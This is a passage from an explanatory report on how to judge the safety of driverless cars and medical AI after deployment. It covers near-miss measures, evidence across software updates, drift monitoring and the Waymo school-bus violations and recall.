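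A weaker version of Heinrich's idea is more plausible. A workplace with many small accidents may be badly managed, and bad management can cause large accidents too. Many small accidents are therefore a reason to inspect the workplace, but not a basis for predicting the number of deaths.

### Why takeovers are a poor measure

The best-known near-miss measure for driverless cars is the disengagement, in which a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. California's annual filings provide the data to calculate disengagements per mile, but comparing companies by that rate is misleading.

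The main problem is that the driver decides when to take over. Suppose company A tells its drivers to intervene whenever they feel unsure. They do so 100 times in 10,000 miles, and one of those interventions prevents a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can. They intervene five times over the same distance, and three of those prevent a crash. Company B's disengagement rate is one-twentieth of company A's, but without the interventions its software would have crashed three times as often.

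The disengagement rate also depends on the route. A company can lower it by testing on wide, empty roads, or raise it by looking for difficult junctions, as a careful developer should. If the driver doesn't notice a mistake, there may be no disengagement to count. Once a company removes the driver, it can no longer measure the rate.

A disengagement is more informative if the developer works out what would have happened without it. In simulated replay, engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator and let the software keep driving from the moment the human took over. Waymo published results from this method in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles with test drivers in and around Phoenix, plus a small amount of driverless operation. It reported 47 collisions or other contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated.

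Replay has a similar weakness to evaluating sepsis alerts after treatment, because the intervention prevented the outcome that would have settled the question. The results also depend on how the simulator models other people's reactions. If every other simulated driver brakes promptly, the simulation will miss crashes.

Engineers can test a simulator on events whose outcome they already know. They start the replay a few seconds before a real crash and check whether it produces the same crash, then check whether replays of safe encounters also end safely. The second test matters because when few takeovers prevented a crash, even a low rate of false predictions can greatly inflate the count. Suppose a simulator reproduces 90% of real crashes and wrongly predicts a crash in 1% of safe encounters. If a developer uses it on 10,000 takeovers, of which 30 prevented a crash, it will find 27 of them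 and add about 100 false ones. The developer would then overestimate the number of prevented crashes by a factor of four.

### Checking surrogate measures against crashes

Researchers can use surrogate measures of crash risk without a test driver. One of the most common is time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and count how often the time drops below it. This misses some obvious dangers. If two cars travel at the same speed only five metres apart, the formula never predicts a collision, even though the driver behind could not stop in time if the car in front braked hard.

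Hard braking is easier to record because a phone or the car can detect it. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) collected 3,407,876 harsh driving events on 24,673 road segments in Milan over six weeks of 2023, an average of 138 per segment. Most streets would take many years to have even a few crashes.

Researchers test whether these events indicate crash risk by comparing them with crash records for the same roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) did this with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking tended to have higher crash rates, even after the researchers adjusted for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. The association was statistically significant, but even a weak association can be significant in a large dataset, so significance alone doesn't show how accurately hard braking predicts crashes on a particular road.

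*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a smaller comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The junctions with the most hard braking also tended to have the most crashes. The link was strongest for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, where drivers may be reacting to an unexpected queue.

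The correlation was strong, but it was based on only eight junctions. If the measured rank correlation were 0.8, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. The distance from the stop line also needs testing at other junctions, because with so few sites, a researcher who tries several distances is likely to find one that fits well by chance.

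Both comparisons support using hard braking to decide which roads to fix. They don't show that a driverless car that brakes hard less often is safer. The roads differed in layout and traffic, while two cars on the same road differ in how they detect and respond to danger, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake for them at all.

### When a near-miss measure deserves weight

A near-miss measure is strong evidence about a system if a known mechanism connects it to the accident, the system's own accidents confirm the connection, and the recording covers all of the system's operation. Too-fast approaches meet the first and third conditions well, while disengagements usually fail all three.

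The second condition is hard to meet because it requires accidents. With ten accidents, an analyst can estimate *p* to within roughly a factor of two. Waymo has had enough injury crashes to test whether hard braking or short times to collision predict them in its own fleet, but its three serious crashes are too few for the same test. The true average could be anything from a fifth of that number to three times as many. Anyone who used near misses to estimate Waymo's death rate would have to use the *p* for human drivers, and the comparison of injury ratios shows how wrong that could be.

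Even a well-tested measure can become unreliable once a developer tries to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that in a million miles, a car brakes hard 1,000 times, 900 for false alarms and 100 for real dangers, and crashes twice. Passengers dislike the sudden stops, so the developer trains the software to avoid them. The new version brakes hard 300 times, including 80 times for real dangers. It brakes too gently for the other 20 dangers and has five more crashes as a result.

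Hard braking has fallen by 70%, while crashes have risen from two to seven. The old data might have shown a real correlation between hard braking and crashes, but the training changed *p* from one crash per 500 hard stops to one per 43. Some of the improvement is real, since braking for fewer false alarms gives other cars fewer chances to hit this one from behind. We can't separate that benefit from the new danger using the braking count alone.

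A developer can also improve its score on a measure without changing the software, by telling test drivers to intervene later or raising the threshold for what counts as hard braking. Developers are more tempted to do this if the safety case sets a pass mark for the measure. ASRS largely avoids this problem because it rewards people for sending reports, and nobody has to meet a target for fewer near misses. The NRC has its own analysts assess precursors and gives the plant's operator a chance to comment.

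Developers of driverless cars could copy part of this by letting an outside party calculate near-miss rates from the raw logs, using definitions fixed in advance. They could also keep at least one validated measure out of both training and staff targets. If hard braking falls after an update but the held-out measure gets worse, engineers have a reason to investigate before crashes accumulate.

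## Does past evidence still count after the system or its use changes?

If a software update makes a car brake more gently, hard braking may no longer be linked to crashes. The update also casts doubt on the car's whole record, because the car drove its earlier miles with different software. The same doubt arises if the software stays the same but its surroundings change.

Three kinds of change matter here. A developer may release new software, such as a retrained model. An operator may use the same software in new conditions, such as by opening a robotaxi service in a snowy city. The third kind, drift, happens without anyone deciding to change the software or its use. An analyst can split the record at the date of a release or expansion, but drift has no such date, so someone has to detect it first.

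*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can make past driving data less predictive. Freezing the software doesn't solve the problem, because a model can lose accuracy when its inputs change. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) argue that even slight changes in medical images can disrupt deep learning models, so manufacturers have to update them with new data. Manufacturers then lose some of the evidence they gathered on the earlier version.

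### A good average and a bad latest version

Suppose a robotaxi company has released ten versions of its software. Each of the first nine drove 10 million miles and had 10 injury crashes. The tenth has driven 2 million miles and had eight. Human drivers on the same roads have two injury crashes per million miles.

| | Miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 to 9 | 90 million | 90 | 1.0 |
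| Version 10 | 2 million | 8 | 4.0 |
| All versions | 92 million | 98 | 1.07 |

The overall crash rate is about half that of human drivers, but version 10, now on the road, crashes twice as often as they do. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because if version 10 were as safe as earlier versions, it would have eight or more crashes in 2 million miles only about once in 900 times. Outsiders often can't break down a crash record by version, because companies can keep the version confidential.

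Splitting the record by version leaves less data for each one. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, an equally safe new version would have about seven such crashes in its first 10 million miles, and one twice as dangerous would have about 13. If the company investigated at 12 crashes or more, it would detect a doubled crash rate about 69% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time.

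Waymo's whole fleet covers 10 million miles in a little over three weeks, at its average pace since January 2025. If only a tenth of the fleet ran the new version, driving that far with it would take about eight months, but a bad update would reach far fewer people at any one time. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a staged roll-out, which involves the same trade-off after each update. If a company releases updates faster than it can test them on the road, it never finishes evaluating any of them.

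### Proven in use

Safety standards have long had rules for counting a component's past operation as evidence. The electronics standard IEC 61508 lets a developer argue that a component is "proven in use". ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar route. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, uses the term "product service history". The details differ, but all three set conditions on the component's configuration, how similar the new use is to the past use, and the failure records.

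| | Configuration | Similarity of use | Failure records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | The same system | The same conditions of use | Evidence that operators detected and reported failures |
| ISO 26262 | Change control, with an assessment of any change since the service period | The same use, or a very similar one | Field monitoring that captures safety-related incidents |
| DO-178C | Configuration control throughout the service history | Analysis showing that the earlier environment is relevant | Problem reporting reliable enough to show the real error rate |

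ISO 26262 also requires a minimum amount of operating time. For the most safety-critical parts, the incident rate must be below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence. By the zero-failure formula, showing this takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take a little over three years to accumulate those hours.

A model that its developer retrains every few months would never get that far, and it would have trouble meeting the other conditions too. When a programmer changes a few lines of ordinary code, engineers can often trace which functions the change affects. Retraining can alter millions of numbers at once, and nobody can identify which parts of the model's behaviour stayed the same. In safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say that reusing test data from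 earlier versions of a machine-learning component is probably infeasible.

Showing that a new use is similar to the old one is hard because a model's output may depend on details that people overlook, such as a scanner's settings. Failure records are also often incomplete, since a missed clot may never be noticed.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say that one could reasonably call the IEC 61508 conditions too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record should still count for something, though it is difficult to decide how much.

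### Discarding or discounting the old record

The earlier fleet drove 200 million miles before an update and 75 million after it, all without a death. At 95% confidence, counting only the miles after the update supports a claim of fewer than 4 deaths per 100 million miles, while counting the old miles in full as well supports a claim of fewer than 1.09.

Discounting the old miles gives an answer in between. If each counts as half a new mile, the record amounts to 175 million miles and supports a claim of fewer than 1.7 deaths per 100 million. But the driving data provide no basis for choosing a half, and an assessor who picks the weight after seeing the record can get almost any answer in the range.

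Discounting past evidence also reduces the weight given to failures. If the old version had killed two people, giving its record half weight would count them as one, and a company could make a poor record look better simply by releasing an update. An assessor can guard against this by setting the weight beforehand and counting each failure in full until engineers have shown that the update removed its cause.

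### Carrying evidence over under a stated belief

In a third approach, the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues built this confidence into conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the least favourable conclusion that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

Their example returns to the assessor who began with 90% confidence in a very strict goal and needed 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that a car was at least as safe as human drivers. After those miles, the company updates the software. How many more death-free miles the assessor needs to make the same claim for the new version depends on how strongly the assessor believes that it is no worse than the old one.

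| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The least favourable prior here spreads the assessor's belief over three possibilities:

- Both versions just meet the very strict goal.
- Both versions are just worse than human drivers.
- The old version was almost perfect, and the update made it just worse than human drivers.

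The old miles count against the second possibility, because a dangerous old version would probably have killed someone. They don't rule out the third, because an almost perfect old version would also have had a clean record, so only new driving can rule it out. With 80% confidence, the formula requires at least about 160 million new miles, however far the old version drove.

The 170 million miles are also more than the 69 million the old version needed, so an assessor might ask why they shouldn't ignore the old version and start again. Zhao and colleagues reply that the old version's assessment started with 90% confidence that it met the strict goal, whereas the new version's starts only with a belief about how it compares with its predecessor. An assessor who has direct evidence that the new version meets the goal should state that as well.

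### The same car in a different season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that keeps the same software but moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They leave software updates to future work. In their invented example, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor wants to claim a summer failure rate of at most one in 1,000.

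The paper calculates that 200 summer scenarios without a failure give a confidence of 84.4% if there is no winter record, and 89.9% if there are also 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. It estimates that those winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The 89.9% appears to be too high for a guaranteed minimum. Consider an assessor who gives these probabilities to four cases:

| Winter performance | Summer performance | Probability |
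|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | 70% |
| Never fails | Just misses the claim | 10% |
| Just misses the claim | Just misses the claim | 10% |
| Always fails | Just meets the goal | 10% |

These probabilities satisfy all of the stated beliefs but give only 84.7% confidence in the claim after the same record, so the guaranteed confidence can't be higher than that. The figure without any winter record should likewise be 82.7%, so on these assumptions the winter driving is worth at most about 160 summer scenarios. The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because old scenarios help but each is worth far less than a new one.

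### What would justify the belief

The evidence for "no worse" has to come from outside the driving record. For a change of season, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest comparing how often the car meets adverse conditions, which in their example make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. This difference supports the belief, but the 90% can't be calculated from those two figures. The comparison could also miss hazards that are more common in summer, which may bring less ice but more cyclists and children playing near the road.

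Salako, Strigini and Zhao describe several possible reasons to believe that new software is at least as safe as the old. The developer may have fixed a known defect and changed nothing else. It may have added an independent monitor that can stop the car, so that the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Or it may have built a replacement using better methods. In each case, the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made systems less safe.

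The exact form of the belief matters a great deal. If better methods usually produce safer software, an assessor may expect a new product to be safer than an old one 90% of the time. But an exceptionally safe old product is harder to beat, so with enough clean driving by the old version, the guaranteed confidence in the new one eventually falls.

Adding a monitor supports the stronger belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this "unconditional improvement". They show that the old version's record then keeps raising confidence in the new one, up to a limit. If the assessor is 99% confident in the improvement, a long enough clean record for the old version can bring confidence in the new one close to 99%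 before it has driven at all. Any further gain has to come from the new version's own record.

Retraining rarely gives such firm grounds. The developer may have retrained the model to make rides smoother, which is no reason to expect fewer crashes. Even an improvement in the driving software can make the whole car less safe. Suppose the old software makes 100 dangerous mistakes and the monitor catches 99, so one causes an accident. The new software makes only 50, but they are subtler and the monitor catches 45, so five cause accidents.

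A developer could base its confidence on its own history of updates. If one of its last 20 updates made the car less safe, a simple estimate is 95% confidence that the next will be no worse. With only 20 updates, though, the true share of harmful ones could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so the confidence could be as low as 75% or above 99%. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a difference of that size changes the length of the test by more than 150 million miles.

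### Watching inputs and watching errors

Drift requires a different method because the date of the change is unknown. One option is to monitor the inputs, as Clalit did when it noticed the shift in a blood test. A hospital can compare this week's scans with last year's by brightness, scanner model or patient age. The comparison requires no ground truth, so the hospital can raise an alarm within days.

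A tool may be just as accurate on brighter images, so an alarm about inputs doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. The method can also miss drift that affects accuracy. If doctors change their criteria for a diagnosis, some of the correct answers change even though the scans look the same.

Monitoring the system's errors measures the harm more directly, but someone has to establish the correct answers. Errors also accumulate slowly, and their number varies by chance. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is a standard way to distinguish a lasting increase from ordinary variation.

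Suppose a hospital group confirms 20 lung clots a week, and its tool normally misses 10% of them, or two a week. The group wants to know if the miss rate doubles to 20%, or four a week. Each week it takes the previous total, adds the number of misses and subtracts three, which lies halfway between two and four. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. In symbols, with *x* for the week's misses,

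*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *x* − 3).

The group investigates when the total reaches four.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 8 because of the run of bad weeks. No single week was unusual, since a tool working normally would miss five or more clots in a week about twice a year.

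The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. If the weekly counts vary only by chance, the averages are as follows.

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 4 | 2.4 years | 4.2 weeks |
| 6 | About 15 years | 6.2 weeks |

Raising the threshold from two to four is worthwhile here because it adds less than two weeks to the delay and makes false alarms more than six times rarer. A group that runs this chart for 50 tools might prefer a threshold of six, because at four it would get a false alarm on one of them every two or three weeks.

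The chart works this quickly only with enough confirmed cases. The 17-facility system that Mansuri and colleagues studied found about 31 clots a week. A hospital that finds two a week would need about ten weeks to collect as much information as one week provides in this example. The chart is also slow to detect small changes. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 12%, the total would still fall in an average week, and the group might not find out for years.

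### Correct answers that arrive late or never

If confirming a clot takes eight weeks, the average delay before the alarm at a threshold of four grows from about 4 weeks to 12. At two extra misses a week, the tool would miss about 24 additional clots before the alarm, compared with eight if confirmation were immediate.

Hospitals can watch other signs in the meantime. Draft guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking failure rates, follow-up scans, referrals and the number of findings that need action. These figures are available early, but a change in them can have several explanations. If the share of scans flagged falls from 10% to 7%, the tool may be missing more clots, or fewer patients may have them. Such a fall is a good reason to re-read a sample of recent scans straight away.

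Sometimes the hospital learns whether a prediction was correct only for patients the tool flagged. It can fill that gap by re-reading a small random sample of unflagged scans every week. When treatment may have prevented the predicted outcome, waiting won't show whether the prediction was correct, so the hospital has to rely on the tool's inputs or on a randomised comparison.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. The college's guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, advises departments to name one person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.

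### How often medical AI changes

In a 2026 analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, Li and colleagues found that 44.9% of the FDA-approved radiology AI devices they studied had received software-version updates. A new version may contain a retrained model, a security patch or a different screen layout, so the percentage doesn't show how many devices began to make different decisions. But updates are common enough that it isn't safe to assume a device's record comes from a single version.

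Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that the public record doesn't fully link adverse events to versions. A hospital that finds five reports about a product may be unable to tell whether they concern the version it uses. But they also cite a study of models that predict kidney injury, in which performance drifted unevenly and updating could improve it.

Salako and Muhammad suggest logging the software version, inputs and operating conditions with every decision, which takes little extra effort. Engineers can then split the results by version, or run the new version on the old inputs and see where its decisions differ. Replay works better for scans than for driving, where the software's decisions change the inputs that follow.

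### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before significantly changing a device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for specified changes at the outset. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass, and their likely benefits and risks. If a retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

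*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, found that 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list (about 4%) had such plans. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, after issuing its final guidance on the plans in December 2024. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimising the algorithm.

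The preprint scored the public description of each plan out of eight, and the average was five. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital can't check. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand.

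A plan covers only the changes it lists. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* notes that updates outside the plan, or retraining by a hospital on its own patients' data, may require new validation and may shift legal liability.

The agreed tests can also let performance decline if the plan defines them badly. Suppose each update is allowed to lower sensitivity by up to two percentage points from the previous version. After five updates, a tool's sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85% even though every update passed. Comparing each update with the original version prevents this.

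Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. If a model that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries ten such models on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the company reuses one test set instead, developers gradually learn what scores well on it. A plan can limit both problems by capping the number of attempts and requiring fresh cases for the final test.

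Such a test still provides evidence only from before release. A stronger plan would also specify what the company must measure in hospitals after each update and which results would make it go back to the previous version.

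## How do incidents and field measurements change a safety case?

A company that promises to withdraw an update if it performs badly has to decide beforehand what counts as bad performance. A safety case helps because it lists the claims that approval depends on, and each claim implies something about how the system will behave in use. If the system behaves differently, the company has to change the system, the claim or the conditions of use.

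### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show that its cars are safe around school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, extended. One small part of the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped until the bus folds its stop arm away. |
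| Evidence | The car stayed stopped in all 2,000 test encounters. |
| Argument | The tests cover the kinds of bus stop the car will meet, so it will do as well on the road. |
| Assumption | Nothing else in the software can make the car move while the arm is out. |
| Defeater | A rule that stops the car from blocking buses might make it move. |

An assumption is a claim the developer makes without justifying it, and a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish between defeaters that rebut a claim by giving a reason to believe it is false and defeaters that undercut it by weakening the grounds for believing it. A video of the car driving past an extended stop arm rebuts the claim in the table. If engineers discover that every test bus approached from the front, the discovery only undercuts the claim, because the car may behave just as well when it meets a bus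 from the side.

More testing can resolve the doubt about side approaches, but the video would still contradict the claim that the car "stays stopped". The company has to fix the car, keep it away from school buses, or replace that claim with a failure rate it is prepared to defend. The tests would not support a very low rate. By the zero-failure bound, 2,000 encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 670. At that rate, a fleet that met 3,000 stopped school buses a week could illegally pass four or five of them.

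### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but the agency thought earlier ones were very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

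The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own video. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but cameras on the stop arms had recorded violations by Waymo vehicles. The district released videos of 19 violations, dated from 19 August to 14 November, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

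Waymo says in its defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its own field monitoring detected the first known event, also on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed extended stop arms and traced it to a software release dated 20 August.

The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and drove on. The assumption in the table above fails in the same way.

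Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. A week later, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December. The recall put the defect on the public record but did not change the cars, because they already had the new software.

The defect may not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. Some of the others may have been too recent for a citation, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo also said that the Atlanta car couldn't see the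 bus's lights or stop sign, which would be a different fault from the one that led to the recall.

### Violations after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the correction, one of its cars passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. The school district's statement appears in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Another violation followed on 25 March. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, added it to an investigation it had opened in January.

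These violations show that the fix did not solve the problem, but there were too few to show whether it reduced the rate. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations in about 12.5 school weeks before the fix and five in roughly 5.5 school weeks after it, allowing for holidays. If the rate had not changed, about eight violations would have been expected in the later period, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in six.

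In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The incident total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

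If NHTSA's total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, a majority after the fix would mean at least 20 later violations, far more than the district had made public by January. NHTSA may have obtained others from Waymo, or it may have counted differently. Its investigation also covers cars that pass a bus just as the stop arm starts to extend, which might not lead to a citation. Even if most violations did come after the fix, that wouldn't prove the fix made no difference, because the period after it was longer and the number of encounters with buses may have grown.

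Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, this is fairly good evidence of a later improvement in Austin, where cameras record violations without relying on a bystander. At the rate between mid-November and mid-January, the district would have recorded about 18 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. But the figure comes from Waymo, and it would be weaker evidence if the cars were meeting fewer buses or the district were issuing fewer citations.

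Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates roughly that they may be ten times worse. Neither reports how often Waymo's cars and human drivers meet school buses, which is needed to check either claim. Waymo's safety chief said in a statement to CBS News, quoted in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that human drivers in Austin committed over 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced the number. Waymo's cars committed 24 in about half a school year, or about 48 a year. Compared with 10,000 human violations, that would be a better record only if Waymo's cars made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that meets school buses.

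### Following one violation through

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026, after the fix. Investigators of such an event first have to save the logs before they are overwritten. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo the previous month, is a useful list of what to keep. NHTSA asked for the software version, video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, video of any help the car received from staff, and a rendering of the car's planned path alongside the movements it predicted for others.

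Investigators next reconstruct the event. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus picking up children in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

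The agent's answer is an obvious candidate for a contributing cause. The car's software may also have contributed, because it needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights and then acted on a single answer. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these facts in March.

Investigators can then look for the assumption that failed, which here may have been that a remote agent can reliably tell whether a bus's signals are on. Waymo's recall report describes changes to the driving software but none to remote assistance, so the recall could have completely fixed the stated defect without preventing this event.

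Engineers should therefore start the search for similar cases from the result, a car passing an extended stop arm, whatever the reason. If they searched only for cars trying to get out of a bus's way, they would miss the January event. They should also check every answer agents gave to the same question, because a wrong "No" does no harm if the bus drives off first, and a search by result would miss it.

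One possible fix is to keep the car stopped until its own sensors show that the arm has folded away, whatever the agent answers. Engineers could test this by replaying recorded encounters, including the one in January. They would also have to check that the car doesn't wait forever behind a broken-down bus or block an ambulance, because the feature that caused the original defect was meant to prevent such obstructions.

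The last step is to monitor for recurrence long enough to support the claim. An operator needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in a violation. That would take ten school weeks for a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week, but more than two school years for a fleet with 300. The smaller fleet's operator would have to rely more on tests or accept a weaker claim.

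### Root causes and failed controls

In root cause analysis, investigators work backwards from an event, asking why each step happened until they find something to fix. For the January event, they might stop at the agent's mistake, and the company might retrain its agents. That could help, but the investigators would still have to explain why one wrong answer was enough to send a car past children boarding a bus.

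Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to answer that kind of question. The analyst lists everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, from the software to the regulator, and works out what each was responsible for, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses that several of them share, such as poor communication. For the school buses, the questions might include these:

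| Part of the wider system | What happened | What CAST would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car stopped, then followed the agent's answer. | Why could one answer override an extended stop arm? |
| Remote agent | The agent answered "No". | What did the screen show, and how long did the agent have? |
| Waymo's safety managers | They judged the November fix sufficient. | Did they see data on the agents' mistakes? |
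| School district | It asked Waymo to stop driving at school times, and Waymo refused. | Why did the decision rest with Waymo alone? |
| NHTSA | It learned of the problem from the media. | Why had no report reached it earlier? |

At least part of the answer to the last question is that NHTSA's standing order requires reports of crashes, and none of these cars hit anything. Retraining the agents would not change which events must be reported.

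CAST takes longer than a narrower analysis, and the result depends on which parts of the system the analyst includes. An outsider can ask the questions in the table, but only someone with access to Waymo's records and staff can answer most of them. The NTSB has a better chance of answering them. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* shows that earlier inquiries covered company safety culture and government policy as well as the vehicle. CBS News reported that the school bus investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so Waymo can't wait for it before making changes.

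### From a claim to a measurement

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, requires developers to monitor their claims with safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who led the drafting of the standard, explains that when an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it is tied to is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody was hurt.

An indicator for the school bus claim could work as follows:

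1. The claim is that the car illegally passes a stopped school bus in at most one encounter in 10,000.
2. The measurement is the number of such passes in the last four school weeks, along with the number of encounters.
3. With 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet that only just met the claim would average 1.2 passes in four weeks. The company sets the threshold at four.
4. If the count reaches four, the cars stop driving near bus routes at school times until engineers have found the cause and tested a correction.

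If passes are independent, a fleet that just meets the claim would reach the threshold in about 3% of four-week periods, or roughly once in three school years. A fleet with five times the permitted rate would reach it in about 85% of periods. A control chart would detect a smaller, lasting rise better. Engineers should still investigate every pass.

This indicator is weak because it relies on the car's own software to count encounters and violations. If the software fails to recognise a school bus, it may record neither, so the indicator could improve as the software gets worse. Austin's cameras provide a separate count. If they recorded 20 passes and the company's system had found only 12 of them, the company would know that it was missing about 40%.

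The company can also use other indicators to test assumptions before a car passes a bus. For example, it could show remote agents recorded clips of buses for which the correct answers are known, and measure how often the agents are wrong. If the safety case assumes one wrong answer in 1,000 and agents get 15 wrong in 1,000 clips, the company should act without waiting for a violation.

Waymo was evidently measuring something similar, since it noticed the rise in stop-arm violations itself. It has not said publicly whether it had set a threshold beforehand, or what it had committed to do if violations reached one.

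### What the driving standards require after release

No part broke in the school bus defect, and the software carried out its instructions. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards like this that arise without an ordinary malfunction, because the design is inadequate for a situation or people misuse the vehicle in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components.

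| | What it covers | Main duties during operation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from inadequate design or foreseeable misuse | Monitor vehicles in use for hazards unknown at release, assess the risk and reduce it if necessary |
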